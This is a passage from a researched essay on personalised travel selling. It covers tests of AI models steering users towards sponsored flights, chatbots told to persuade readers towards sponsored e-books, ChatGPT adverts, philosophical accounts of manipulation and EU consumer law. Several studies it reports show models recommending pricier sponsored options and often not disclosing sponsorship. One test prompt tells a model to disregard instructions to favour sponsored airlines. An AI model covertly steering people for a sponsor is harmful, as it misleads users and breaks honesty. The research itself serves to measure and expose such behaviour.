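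Claude 4.5 Opus steered users towards sponsors least and disclosed sponsorship least often, while Grok did both the most. A company therefore can't assume that a model which rarely steers users towards sponsors will also disclose sponsorship. Claude's omissions may have done less harm than their frequency suggests, because it almost never described the sponsor's flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, whereas Grok did so about 95% of the time.

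The disclosure figures are the least reliable in the study, because another language model classified each reply by whether it disclosed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues ran three different models on the same 1,000 replies from their own rerun, one flagged undisclosed sponsorship in 5% of the replies, and the others in 33% and 34%.

### What a traveller can type

In May 2026, Maier and colleagues reran the flight test on ten downloadable models, two of them from that February and April, and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. In this version, the cheap flight cost $500 to $700 and the sponsored one $1,200 to $1,500, on similar schedules. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time (range 17% to 81%), and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

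The researchers then added one short request to the user's message.

| What the user added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

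The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the last request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table. A traveller who cares about more than price would want a table alone, but nobody tested that request. A table would still be worth asking for, because Ruth could read it and choose for herself.

The requests worked partly because the model was always given the cheap flight. If the travel company's software had passed on only sponsored flights, the table would have listed only those. Travellers also have to suspect a problem before making such a request. The company could protect everyone through the system prompt, but that worked less well in GPT-4o, the one model tested. Telling it to serve only the customer cut its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut them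 to zero.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how the replies are judged. The downloadable models' 47% became 65% or 71% when a different model judged the same replies, although the rate after the table request stayed at or below 2%. Maier and colleagues' first attempt, based only on the original paper's description, produced a rate of 4.7% because they gave the judging model too little space to reach an answer.

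The newest models in Wu and colleagues' study date from late 2025. The replication adds newer models, but mostly small ones, and there seems to be no published retest on the strongest models of late 2026. Results differ too much between model families, and between the same model with and without reasoning, to predict how newer models would behave. The tests are cheap to repeat, so a travel company has little excuse for launching an assistant without running them.

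### Do people follow the advice?

No human travellers took part in the flight tests, so the best evidence of how people react comes from a study of e-book readers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments run in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

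One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these four groups, the chatbot placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. For the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to take the sponsored books. One of those three groups also saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and for another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

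| Group | Took a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias.

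The effect came mainly from instructing the chatbot to persuade, since switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. All five models followed the instruction about equally well. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and more often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. Ruth would find it hard to notice an assistant being slightly lukewarm about every hotel except one.

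The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be chance, since the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 12 points to a rise of about one, given the study's margins of error. The comparison is also weaker than one between groups recruited together, because the labelled group was part of the second experiment, run two weeks after the first ended. In the pretend headphone shop, by contrast, a "sponsored" label on a list did put some people off the labelled products. A label on a book may do little when a chatbot is explaining why the reader will love that book. Pouryousef and colleagues cite another study in which users often failed to recognise adverts inside chatbot answers, even with a disclosure.

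People in all four chatbot groups were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Travel companies that ask people to rate an assistant could therefore get good scores even if the assistant is steering customers. Surveys of travellers about planning with AI could give similarly misleading results, because most ask how pleased people were with the suggestions.

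Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion created genuine conviction, which seems generous. The average book cost $7.40, so if about two thirds of people preferred a dollar, most people in every group can't have wanted their book much. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by about one point in the search group.

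People would probably be harder to steer towards a hotel than towards an e-book, because a holiday costs far more and travellers can check a hotel on other sites, whereas the researchers asked participants not to look books up online. But the sponsored books were chosen at random. An advertiser that promoted each hotel only to people likely to enjoy it might persuade more of them and do them less harm.

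### Testing an assistant for commission steering

A company's assistant can sell more rooms than its old list did either by finding people better hotels or by talking them into more expensive ones, so higher sales don't show whether it steers travellers. Liu proposes a test that keeps the traveller and the trip the same and changes only the message.

In the test, one language model writes a message recommending a package, knowing that it sells for commission. The alternative is a plain template with the package's facts. A second model, in the role of the traveller, reads each message and rates the package on fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed rule turns the ratings into a yes or no:

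accept if (value − price) + effect of the message reaches the traveller's threshold

Liu capped the effect of the message at 5% of the traveller's budget. Suppose Ruth has €1,000 to spend and will accept any package that seems worth at least its price. She should refuse an €800 package that is worth €780 to her, but she accepts it if the message makes it seem urgent and a good fit, adding €30 to its apparent value. Her cap is €50, so no message could make her accept a package that costs €60 more than it is worth to her.

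Liu tested 143 cases close enough to the threshold for a message to change the decision. With one model as the traveller, the sales message led to a net 11 more acceptances than the plain facts, a gain of 7.69 percentage points. With another model, it led to 5 more, which could be due to chance, but in an extended run of 270 cases the gain was 2.96 points, which probably wasn't due to chance.

These figures are weak evidence about real travellers. The messages came from Qwen-7B, a small model that often hedged so heavily that its messages counted as refusals, and the travellers were small models too. Liu set the 5% cap rather than measuring it in people. The 7.69 points apply only to cases near the threshold, so they don't imply 7.7 extra bookings from every 100 ordinary customers, even though the paper suggests a similar sentence for compliance reports. The comparison is also between sales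 talk and bare facts, so a cheerful message from a model that knew nothing about commission might have had much of the same effect.

A booking site could still use this design with its real customers. It could generate each reply twice, once with commission information in the system prompt and once without, and show each version to a random half of customers. It could then compare the two groups on the commission rates of the hotels they book, the prices they pay and the reviews they leave.

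### Assistants that travellers already use

Nobody outside the companies knows whether assistants such as Kayak's or Booking.com's Lola favour hotels that pay more. Outsiders can't read the system prompts, and the flight tests show that the wording alone wouldn't reveal how strongly it affects the replies. In the trivago case, a court had experts examine the company's algorithm, but no one seems to have done the same for a travel assistant.

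Travel companies have also put apps inside general chatbots, so Ruth could ask ChatGPT for a hotel and get prices and a booking button from Expedia. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) reports a July test of the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps. ChatGPT at first replied that it couldn't use them, even after the testers had connected them, and it needed more prompting before they worked. Claude used them with little trouble. This was a small test of software that changes quickly, but it shows that a chatbot can affect which company gets a booking even without being paid or secretly instructed to favour one.

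### Adverts in ChatGPT

General chatbots also carry adverts. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus among the assistants that have shown them. Anthropic has said Claude will stay free of adverts, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

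OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and not for accounts the company identifies as under-18s'. *ChatGPT Ads for Hotels* (The Hotel Blueprint, 2026) reports that by September the adverts were live in more than 40 countries, with travel as an approved category, but had shown barely any effect on hotel bookings. Expedia was among the three biggest advertisers in a sample collected by the marketing firm Evertune (*Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*).

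These adverts differ from the steering in the experiments because they sit in a separate box below the answer. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An auction picks the advert, weighting each bid by how relevant the advert is to the conversation. If the site simply multiplied the two, a hotel chain that bid €2 with a relevance of 0.3 would score 0.6 and lose to a Porto guesthouse that bid €1 with a relevance of 0.8. A language model works out what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also use some signals from their other ChatGPT activity, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*.

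Outside checks support the claim that ChatGPT's adverts are separate from its answers. Lurie and colleagues collected 3,602 adverts using 91 simulated accounts, and all were clearly apart from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that the software company SE Ranking found adverts on about 26% of commercial prompts. They were always below the answer, and about one in seven were unrelated to the question.

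Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to see adverts. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of seeing one, so the odds would be about a third lower in an area where the median was $20,000 higher. The study doesn't establish whether advertisers, the auction or the simulated conversations caused this.

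Advertisers could influence an AI assistant's answer even when their adverts appear in a separate box below it. A researcher could test this because OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages. The researcher would ask the same few hundred questions about hotels from accounts with and without adverts. If both sets of answers named an advertiser's hotels equally often, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's promise that its answers are independent, though it would not rule out an influence that applies to every account.

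The separation may also matter less once someone clicks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advert chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. If a hotel chain ran one, Ruth would be talking to a chatbot designed to sell her that chain's rooms, much like the people in the e-book experiment whose chatbot was instructed to persuade them. She would at least know who was paying for it, if she remembered the advert.

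## When is tailoring manipulative, and what else is wrong with it?

When a hotel chain sponsors a chatbot, Ruth at least knows whose rooms she is hearing about. Most tailoring on travel sites is less open, and critics often call it manipulative. Whether the word fits depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers and legal scholars still dispute. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. Separating them is useful because a company could manipulate people for their own good, or wrong them without manipulating them.

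Sellers can mislead customers without having data about them. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Everyone sees the same advert, whereas tailoring lets a company choose who sees a misleading one. In 2014 the legal scholar Ryan Calo warned that firms would learn to "discover and exploit the limits" of each consumer's ability to pursue their own interests, a problem he called digital market manipulation (quoted in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, 2019).

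### Four test cases

The rival accounts of manipulation are easiest to compare on the same examples.

- The relevant hotel: the site puts a riverside flat first because its model predicts that Ruth will like it best.
- The commission list: Ruth is more likely to choose hotel A, but the site puts hotel B above it because B pays €28 in commission and A pays €15.
- The missing discount: the site emails €10 off to wavering customers and sends nothing to Tom, a loyal customer who would book anyway.
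- The last room: a hotel really does have only one room left. The site mentions this only to people whose behaviour suggests that they are anxious, because anxious people book quickly when they see the message.

The last message is true. If it were false it would be a lie, and all the accounts below would condemn it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected her. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because they usually happen in plain view. The weaknesses can be common, such as following the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear.

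Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a psychiatrist's adverts. Showing his contact details to visitors to a health website is unlikely to be manipulative, but it is manipulative to show adverts to people he suspects of depression at the hours when he thinks they feel worst.

The main difficulty with the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some manipulation is obvious. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle gives the examples of nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online targeting who is about to turn 30. She sees more and more adverts for baby products, knows exactly why, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on this view, manipulation stops being manipulation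 as soon as the victim sees through it. Governments might then conclude that they should teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues would say that someone who sees through the attempt can take it into account, so the manipulation has failed.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation, even if it is not secret. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising at one end and a road sign about deer at the other. Much depends on what counts as sufficient, which Sunstein deliberately leaves open. He thinks the moral objection is stronger when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and when the attempt succeeds in bypassing people's deliberation.

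Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares manipulating someone to adjusting their psychological levers, which are their beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw the person's attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals. In Noggle's example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. If Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, hoping that the anxiety will make her give in, he is manipulating her. It is not manipulative to describe a famine vividly so that someone feels the sympathy the speaker sincerely thinks it deserves.

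Noggle judges the ideals by the influencer's own beliefs, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. So an advertiser who sincerely believes his exaggerated claims ("if any such there be", Noggle adds) isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle admits that this makes manipulation hard to prove, because an outsider would have to know what the influencer thought.

According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons for it. Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) calls it indifference, because a manipulator may plan carefully. The test is whether he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons, so a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because they work would still be acting manipulatively. Klenk accepts that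 this definition covers many ordinary sales, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the four definitions to the four cases, which the philosophers themselves do not discuss.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
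| Relevant hotel | Probably not | No | No | Yes, if the site only wants bookings |
| Commission list | Yes | Borderline | Depends on what staff believe | Yes |
| Missing discount | Probably not | No | Possibly | No, as far as Tom is concerned |
| Last room | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff think the alarm is excessive | Yes |

The relevant hotel seems harmless, but it is a hard case for some accounts of manipulation. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because the arrangement works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. A hotel at the top of a list also gets extra clicks because of its position. But Ruth asked for a list, knows that lists have an order, and is looking for exactly this sort of flat, so its position is more like that of the psychiatrist's contact details on the health website. Her deliberation is largely intact,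 as Sunstein would require, because in Ursu's study a hotel's position no longer mattered once someone had opened its page. By Noggle's standard, staff who put what they honestly think is most relevant at the top are only giving advice.

Klenk's answer depends on why the site puts the flat first. A model that sorts hotels by the chance of a booking would put it there whether or not that showed Ruth a reason to choose it. Klenk makes the same point about YouTube's "watch next" system, which works towards a goal regardless of whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. So a ranking can help Ruth and still be manipulative in his sense. A site would come closer to his ideal if it aimed to show her reasons the flat might suit her, such as its kitchen and three beds.

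Ruth can read on a help page that commission affects the list, but she can't find out whether it moved this particular hotel. That fits the definition of hidden influence, and it exploits her tendency to look mainly at the top of a list. Sunstein is more hesitant. He treats a website redesign that attracts customers to the most expensive products as a borderline case, and Ruth can still read about both hotels and think. For Noggle, it depends on the people who set the commission's weight. If they know that A suits her better and want her to look at B first, they are leading her astray. If they sincerely believe that hotels paying more are better, much as trivago's expert argued about bids, they are not, even if they are wrong. Klenk's verdict is the simplest: the list is manipulative, because commission is a reason for the company to put B first but not for Ruth to book it.

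Tom sees the correct price, thinks about it and books. Nobody has rushed him or played on a fear, so the missing discount is hard to call manipulation unless the company is exploiting a habit of never shopping around. Noggle's account leaves some doubt, because he counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulative. His example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads. The company is doing something similar if it keeps quiet about the discount because it expects that Tom would otherwise wait for one or book elsewhere.

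On Klenk's account, the wavering customers look more like victims of manipulation than Tom does. The company is trying to change their behaviour, not his, and it chose them because the discount would work on them. This is an odd result, since €10 off is a good reason to book. Klenk can reply that this manipulation is harmless. But if a price cut can be manipulative, calling an offer manipulative no longer settles whether there is anything to complain about. Tom's complaint is about unequal treatment.

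The "last room" message is the clearest case of manipulation. The anxious traveller sees the message but can't see that the site picked her for it, much like the psychiatrist's depressed patients. A company could reply that it is only giving people a fact, a defence Sunstein usually accepts. But he also notes that a seller can make something real seem far more important than it is by drawing attention to it. The hurry also leaves less time for reflection.

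In Noggle's example, Jack brought up something irrelevant, whereas the fact that only one room is left is relevant to the booking. But the company targets travellers who will give that fact too much weight, and Noggle counts it as manipulation to push someone further from an ideal she already falls short of.

Klenk's test is the easiest to apply because a company that wanted to inform travellers that a hotel is nearly full would tell all of them. Calm people have reason to know it too. Sending the same true message to everyone would remove most of the objection.

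### When nobody intends it

Suppose a company's automated system tries dozens of messages on randomly chosen visitors and learns which visitors book after seeing which message. It ends up showing "only one room left" mostly to people who reopen the same page late at night, though nobody at the company has ever thought about anxious customers. Susser and colleagues, Sunstein and Noggle all define manipulation as intentional, so on a strict reading nobody has manipulated anyone.

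In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes several ways to treat such systems. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does, so these systems don't manipulate. One could also say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or that designers are responsible if they didn't take enough care to avoid it. Klenk looks at a system's function instead of intention. A system built to keep people watching does not influence them by accident, even if nobody planned any particular effect.

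For a travel company, holding careless designers responsible seems the best of these options. It leaves particular people to blame and gives them something practical to do: they can check the company's records to see which visitors get the message and how often they cancel afterwards. If they find that the message goes mainly to people who panic, and they leave the system running, they can no longer say that they didn't intend this.

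### Can a company manipulate a customer who ends up satisfied?

Suppose the message hurries Ruth into booking a flat and her family has a wonderful week there. Susser and colleagues would say that the company still manipulated and harmed her. They think the harm lies in the process of deciding, so a good result doesn't remove it, even when manipulation helps people reach goals they set themselves. To explain why people care about the process, they quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better.

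Sunstein agrees that there was manipulation, and gives the example of a man who greatly enjoys a car that a salesman manipulated him into buying. But he separates two objections. The first is that manipulated people tend to make worse choices, because they usually know their own interests better than the manipulator does, and because a seller who avoids giving them reasons is probably serving himself. Ruth had a lovely week, so that objection doesn't apply in her case. The second is that the company showed too little respect for her ability to decide for herself, and that objection still applies even though she enjoyed the holiday.

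For Noggle, Ruth's happiness is irrelevant. Trying to lead someone astray is manipulative even if she is happy with the outcome, just as a lie is still a lie if it happens to turn out true. Klenk would also say that the company acted manipulatively, although his account leaves open what it takes for the customer to count as manipulated. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, however, defines manipulation partly by its tendency to work against a person's self-interest, so an influence that reliably left travellers better off might not count. Sunstein rejects her definition for that reason.

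On all four main accounts, a company can manipulate a satisfied customer, so a high satisfaction score doesn't rule out manipulation. Sunstein suggests a better sign, whether people justifiably feel betrayed once they learn what happened. A company could find out by telling customers what it did. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which e-books were sponsored, some of the readers a chatbot had persuaded gave up their book.

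It doesn't follow that Ruth lost her autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that a loss of autonomy has to be shown by testing. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulation typically leaves the choice to the victim. That seems too generous, since a person with a distorted picture of her options is less able to get what she wants, even if the choice is hers. But Klenk and Hancock are right that the size of the loss has to be measured. A site could show its "last room" message to a random half of the people its model picks out. The next day, it could show both groups how many similar flats were free on their dates and ask whether they would make the same booking again. If the people who saw the message were more likely to change their minds, the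 message had interfered with their judgement.

Some philosophers think the label "manipulative" matters less than this debate suggests. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence people object to. That approach suits behavioural targeting, because several objections to it would hold even if it manipulated no one.

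### A narrower choice

Ruth can choose freely from the first page of results, but those results are what a model predicts will suit someone with three work trips. She may never see a farmhouse outside Porto that she would have loved. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this kind of influence a "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge changes how options are presented to influence people's choices, as the cafeteria does. A hypernudge does this for each person separately, using data about them, and keeps adjusting as they respond. Susser and colleagues, drawing on philosophers of technology, add that people stop noticing the design of sites they use often, which makes the influence harder to spot.

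But the places have to be listed in some order. Listing several hundred alphabetically would favour Apartments Aurora, and Ruth doesn't have time to read about them all. A filter that removes places without room for four helps her act on her own aims. Someone with 400 unsorted options has more to choose from but is less likely to find what she wants.

Noggle answers the first part of this reply with a story about a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his interview. Similarly, a list has to have some order, but that doesn't justify every reason for choosing the order. Ranking by what Ruth seems to want is defensible because it serves her aims, but the site could leave commission out of the ranking and still have a list.

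According to Gonçalves, Costa Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Autonomy In Streaming Platforms*, Wertenbroch and colleagues (2020) treated autonomy as a crucial part of consumer choice, and André and colleagues (2018) argued that people may feel they lose autonomy when AI can predict their preferences well. If so, accurate recommendations could backfire.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested this idea with film and television services, not travel. In one experiment, 323 American Netflix users imagined choosing between two options. Some picked for themselves, and an AI tool assigned the others either the option they wanted or the one they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 9, satisfaction with the tool averaged 6.91 for people who chose, 6.69 for those who were assigned the option they wanted and 6.22 for those who were assigned the other one. The gap between the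 first two groups could be due to chance. In another experiment, with 203 people, suggestions that matched a person's taste scored 6.17 and mismatched ones scored 4.56.

This suggests that people mind losing control less when the recommendation is good, though the evidence is rough. The participants rated an imaginary tool, and the paper describes one difference as not significant but reports a p-value of 0.011, which would normally count as significant. The ratings also can't settle the ethical question, because if people hardly notice a loss of control when they like the result, satisfied travellers are unlikely to complain about a narrowed choice even if they have lost something valuable.

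### Privacy and consent

Ruth gave the site her dates and clicks to find a room. Using them to work out when she is likely to give in is a different purpose, and it is doubtful that she agreed to it by accepting a privacy notice. Her consent matters because Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulating someone but openness alone cannot. Yeung considers the usual notices insufficient. Susser and colleagues argue that people would have to know not only that someone is trying to manipulate them, but also who is doing it, with what strategies and why.

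Companies reply that personalisation needs data and that customers like the results. Susser and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's version of this argument, that people who have to see adverts want relevant ones. The Wayfair simulation gives the reply some support, because shoppers gained less when the site could use only a week of browsing data. Strict limits on data can therefore hurt the customers they are meant to protect.

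That is a good defence of using clicks to rank flats. It does little to defend the "last room" message, because a company could use the same clicks to find out who panics. One acceptable use of data doesn't make the others acceptable, and a company that asks for consent to "personalisation" is asking for permission to do both. Susser and colleagues recommend not accepting personalisation as a sufficient reason for collecting more data. It would be fairer to judge each use by whether it helps the traveller do what she came to do. Many uses would pass, including some that need very little personal data. Airbnb's early method, for example, could reorder flats from a few clicks without identifying the user.

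### Urgent and bereaved travellers

Some travellers are easier to exploit because of what is happening in their lives. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about how the company could allegedly detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. Susser and colleagues use the case to show what companies can do with data, and imagine banks aiming adverts for expensive loans at desperate people. A travel company could similarly look for signs that someone has to get to a funeral.

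This is a different problem from manipulation, though the two often appear together. The "last room" message targets the anxious traveller's judgement. A bereaved traveller may be thinking clearly. She needs to fly tomorrow, knows what the flight costs and has good reason to pay. If an airline raised her fare because it knew this, it would take advantage of her situation without distorting her reasoning. A warning or an explanation would therefore help her much less than the anxious traveller, because she would understand what the airline was doing and still have to pay.

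Defenders of targeting have two good replies. First, companies can use the same knowledge to help people, as Delta does with its bereavement fares. Second, critics can be patronising. In the encyclopedia, Noggle describes Sarah Skwire's complaint that economists sometimes call a sales practice manipulative because they think the resulting choices are irrational. People may have their own reasons for those choices, and a regulator who overrules them to protect autonomy could reduce it.

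Skwire's point is a reason to be careful about declaring a customer incompetent, but a company that selects people by their anxiety or grief has already made that judgement. The bereavement fare shows that knowing about a customer's distress is acceptable if the company uses the knowledge to give her better terms rather than worse ones. Asking her is also better than guessing, because a traveller who claims a bereavement fare has chosen to tell the airline about the death.

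A more sceptical reply is that advertising has little power over anyone. Michael Phillips, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collected a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate it. Consistent with this view, when Matz and colleagues matched beauty adverts to women's personalities, the adverts led to only a handful of extra purchases per 100,000 women. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and targeting is a way to find them. An average over all visitors therefore can't show that a "last room" message is harmless to the people who see it.

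### Unequal treatment

Behavioural targeting treats people differently by design. Tom pays €10 more than a less loyal customer, and the AI models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. Whether charging different prices is fair depends largely on who pays more. But people can also object to getting worse advice than others, even when prices are the same for everyone.

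Treating everyone the same also favours some travellers over others. A single bestseller list suits people with common tastes and leaves everyone else to scroll. In Besbes and colleagues' model of a fully booked market, only personal recommendations improve the average traveller's result. Nobody has a right to a discount, so Tom hasn't lost anything he was entitled to.

This defends treating people differently because of their needs. It is a weaker defence when the difference depends on how easily the company can get more money out of them. A company could happily tell Ruth that it showed her larger flats because she has two children, but it would be less keen to tell Tom that he got no discount because it expected him to pay anyway. That reluctance suggests that Tom would have a reasonable complaint, and that the scheme partly depends on his not knowing about it. It doesn't prove that the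 company has done something wrong, since shops don't explain every special offer.

### Trust

How much a traveller may expect from a site depends on their relationship with it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Noggle doubts that strangers have an unspoken agreement not to manipulate each other, but thinks that friends and others who rely on mutual trust do. As Sunstein points out, everyone knows that a car advert is trying to sell cars and can discount it.

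A booking site is somewhere in between. It sells rooms, but words such as "recommended" invite customers to treat it as an adviser. If commission affects the order in which rooms are listed, customers are trusting the site for a reason that is only partly true. Much the same is true of an AI assistant that asks about Ruth's children and remembers that her husband can't manage stairs. The friendlier and more attentive it seems, the more she is likely to expect of it, and the worse she may feel if she finds out that it was selling to her.

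Companies can reply that they already have a reason to protect customers' trust, because returning travellers are valuable and will leave a site that keeps sending them to disappointing hotels. This gives sites a real reason to avoid bad recommendations, but a much weaker one to avoid slightly worse ones, because customers rarely find out about those. In the British headphone trial, people found the site equally trustworthy under all four rankings. If people can't tell a good ranking from one that favours the shop, the shop gains no extra trust by using the good one.

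False scarcity warnings may also harm honest companies. If travellers learn that "only one room left" is often a sales trick, they will ignore the message even when it is true, and some will lose a room they wanted. An honest site can't fix this alone, because its warnings look the same as its rivals'.

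## Do consent, disclosure and opt-outs protect the traveller's choice?

One honest site can't restore trust in claims like "only one room left", but a law could hold every site to the same standard. Most laws that cover personalisation in travel instead only give travellers information or a choice, so their value depends on whether people use them and on what the company can still do afterwards.

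### What EU law offers Ruth

| Law | What she gets | Whom it binds in travel |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The right to stop direct marketing, and any profiling for it, at any time | Every company that sells to people in the EU |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), general duties | No deceptive page design, and an explanation of the main ranking factors | Sites that list other firms' offers, except small companies |
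| DSA, duties of the largest platforms | A ranking option that doesn't use profiling | Booking.com |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | A say in whether a group combines her data across its services | Booking Holdings |
| Consumer Rights Directive | A notice if automated decision-making personalised the price | Sellers of hotel rooms, but not airlines |

The DSA duties don't apply to an airline that sells only its own seats or a hotel chain that sells only its own rooms, because neither runs a platform for other sellers.

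If Ruth objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop, and she needn't give a reason. Her objection would end the emails about Porto, along with the €10 discounts that come with them if the site has classified her as a wavering customer. It would not normally change the order of the hotels or the price of a flight, since neither counts as direct marketing.

The DMA rule is narrower but better designed. Booking Holdings owns Booking.com, Kayak, Agoda and the restaurant site OpenTable. If Ruth searches for half-term flights on Kayak, Booking.com needs her consent before it adds that search to her profile. If she refuses, it can't ask again for the same purpose for a year. Cookie banners have no such limit. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that companies turned cookie consent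 into an obstacle course, and that the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law.

### Switching off the personalised ranking

Booking.com customers can opt out of letting their past behaviour affect the default order of results. This could help Ruth, whose three work trips skew her results. But the option required by the Digital Services Act (DSA) only has to be free of profiling, so commission can still influence the order.

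Opting out can even give commission more influence over the ranking. If the site falls back on predictions for the average visitor, two hotels may look almost equally good although one suits Ruth clearly better. The one that pays more commission then comes first, as it did for Tom in the invented ranking. The DSA rule does not prevent this.

Few people seem to use opt-outs they have to look for. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Du found that only 0.23% of American advert views came from people who had opted out of behavioural advertising through the industry's own scheme. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for personalised hotel rankings.

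More people refuse tracking when a site has to ask first. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a firm that collects data for many travel sites. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, the number of consumers the firm could observe fell by about 12.5%, though it could track the remaining consumers for longer. The fall doesn't measure refusals directly, but it suggests that the default matters.

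BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants websites to personalise content only if the customer asks for it (*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Many travellers now never turn off a ranking they dislike, and under this proposal many would also never turn on one that would help them.

### Notices about prices

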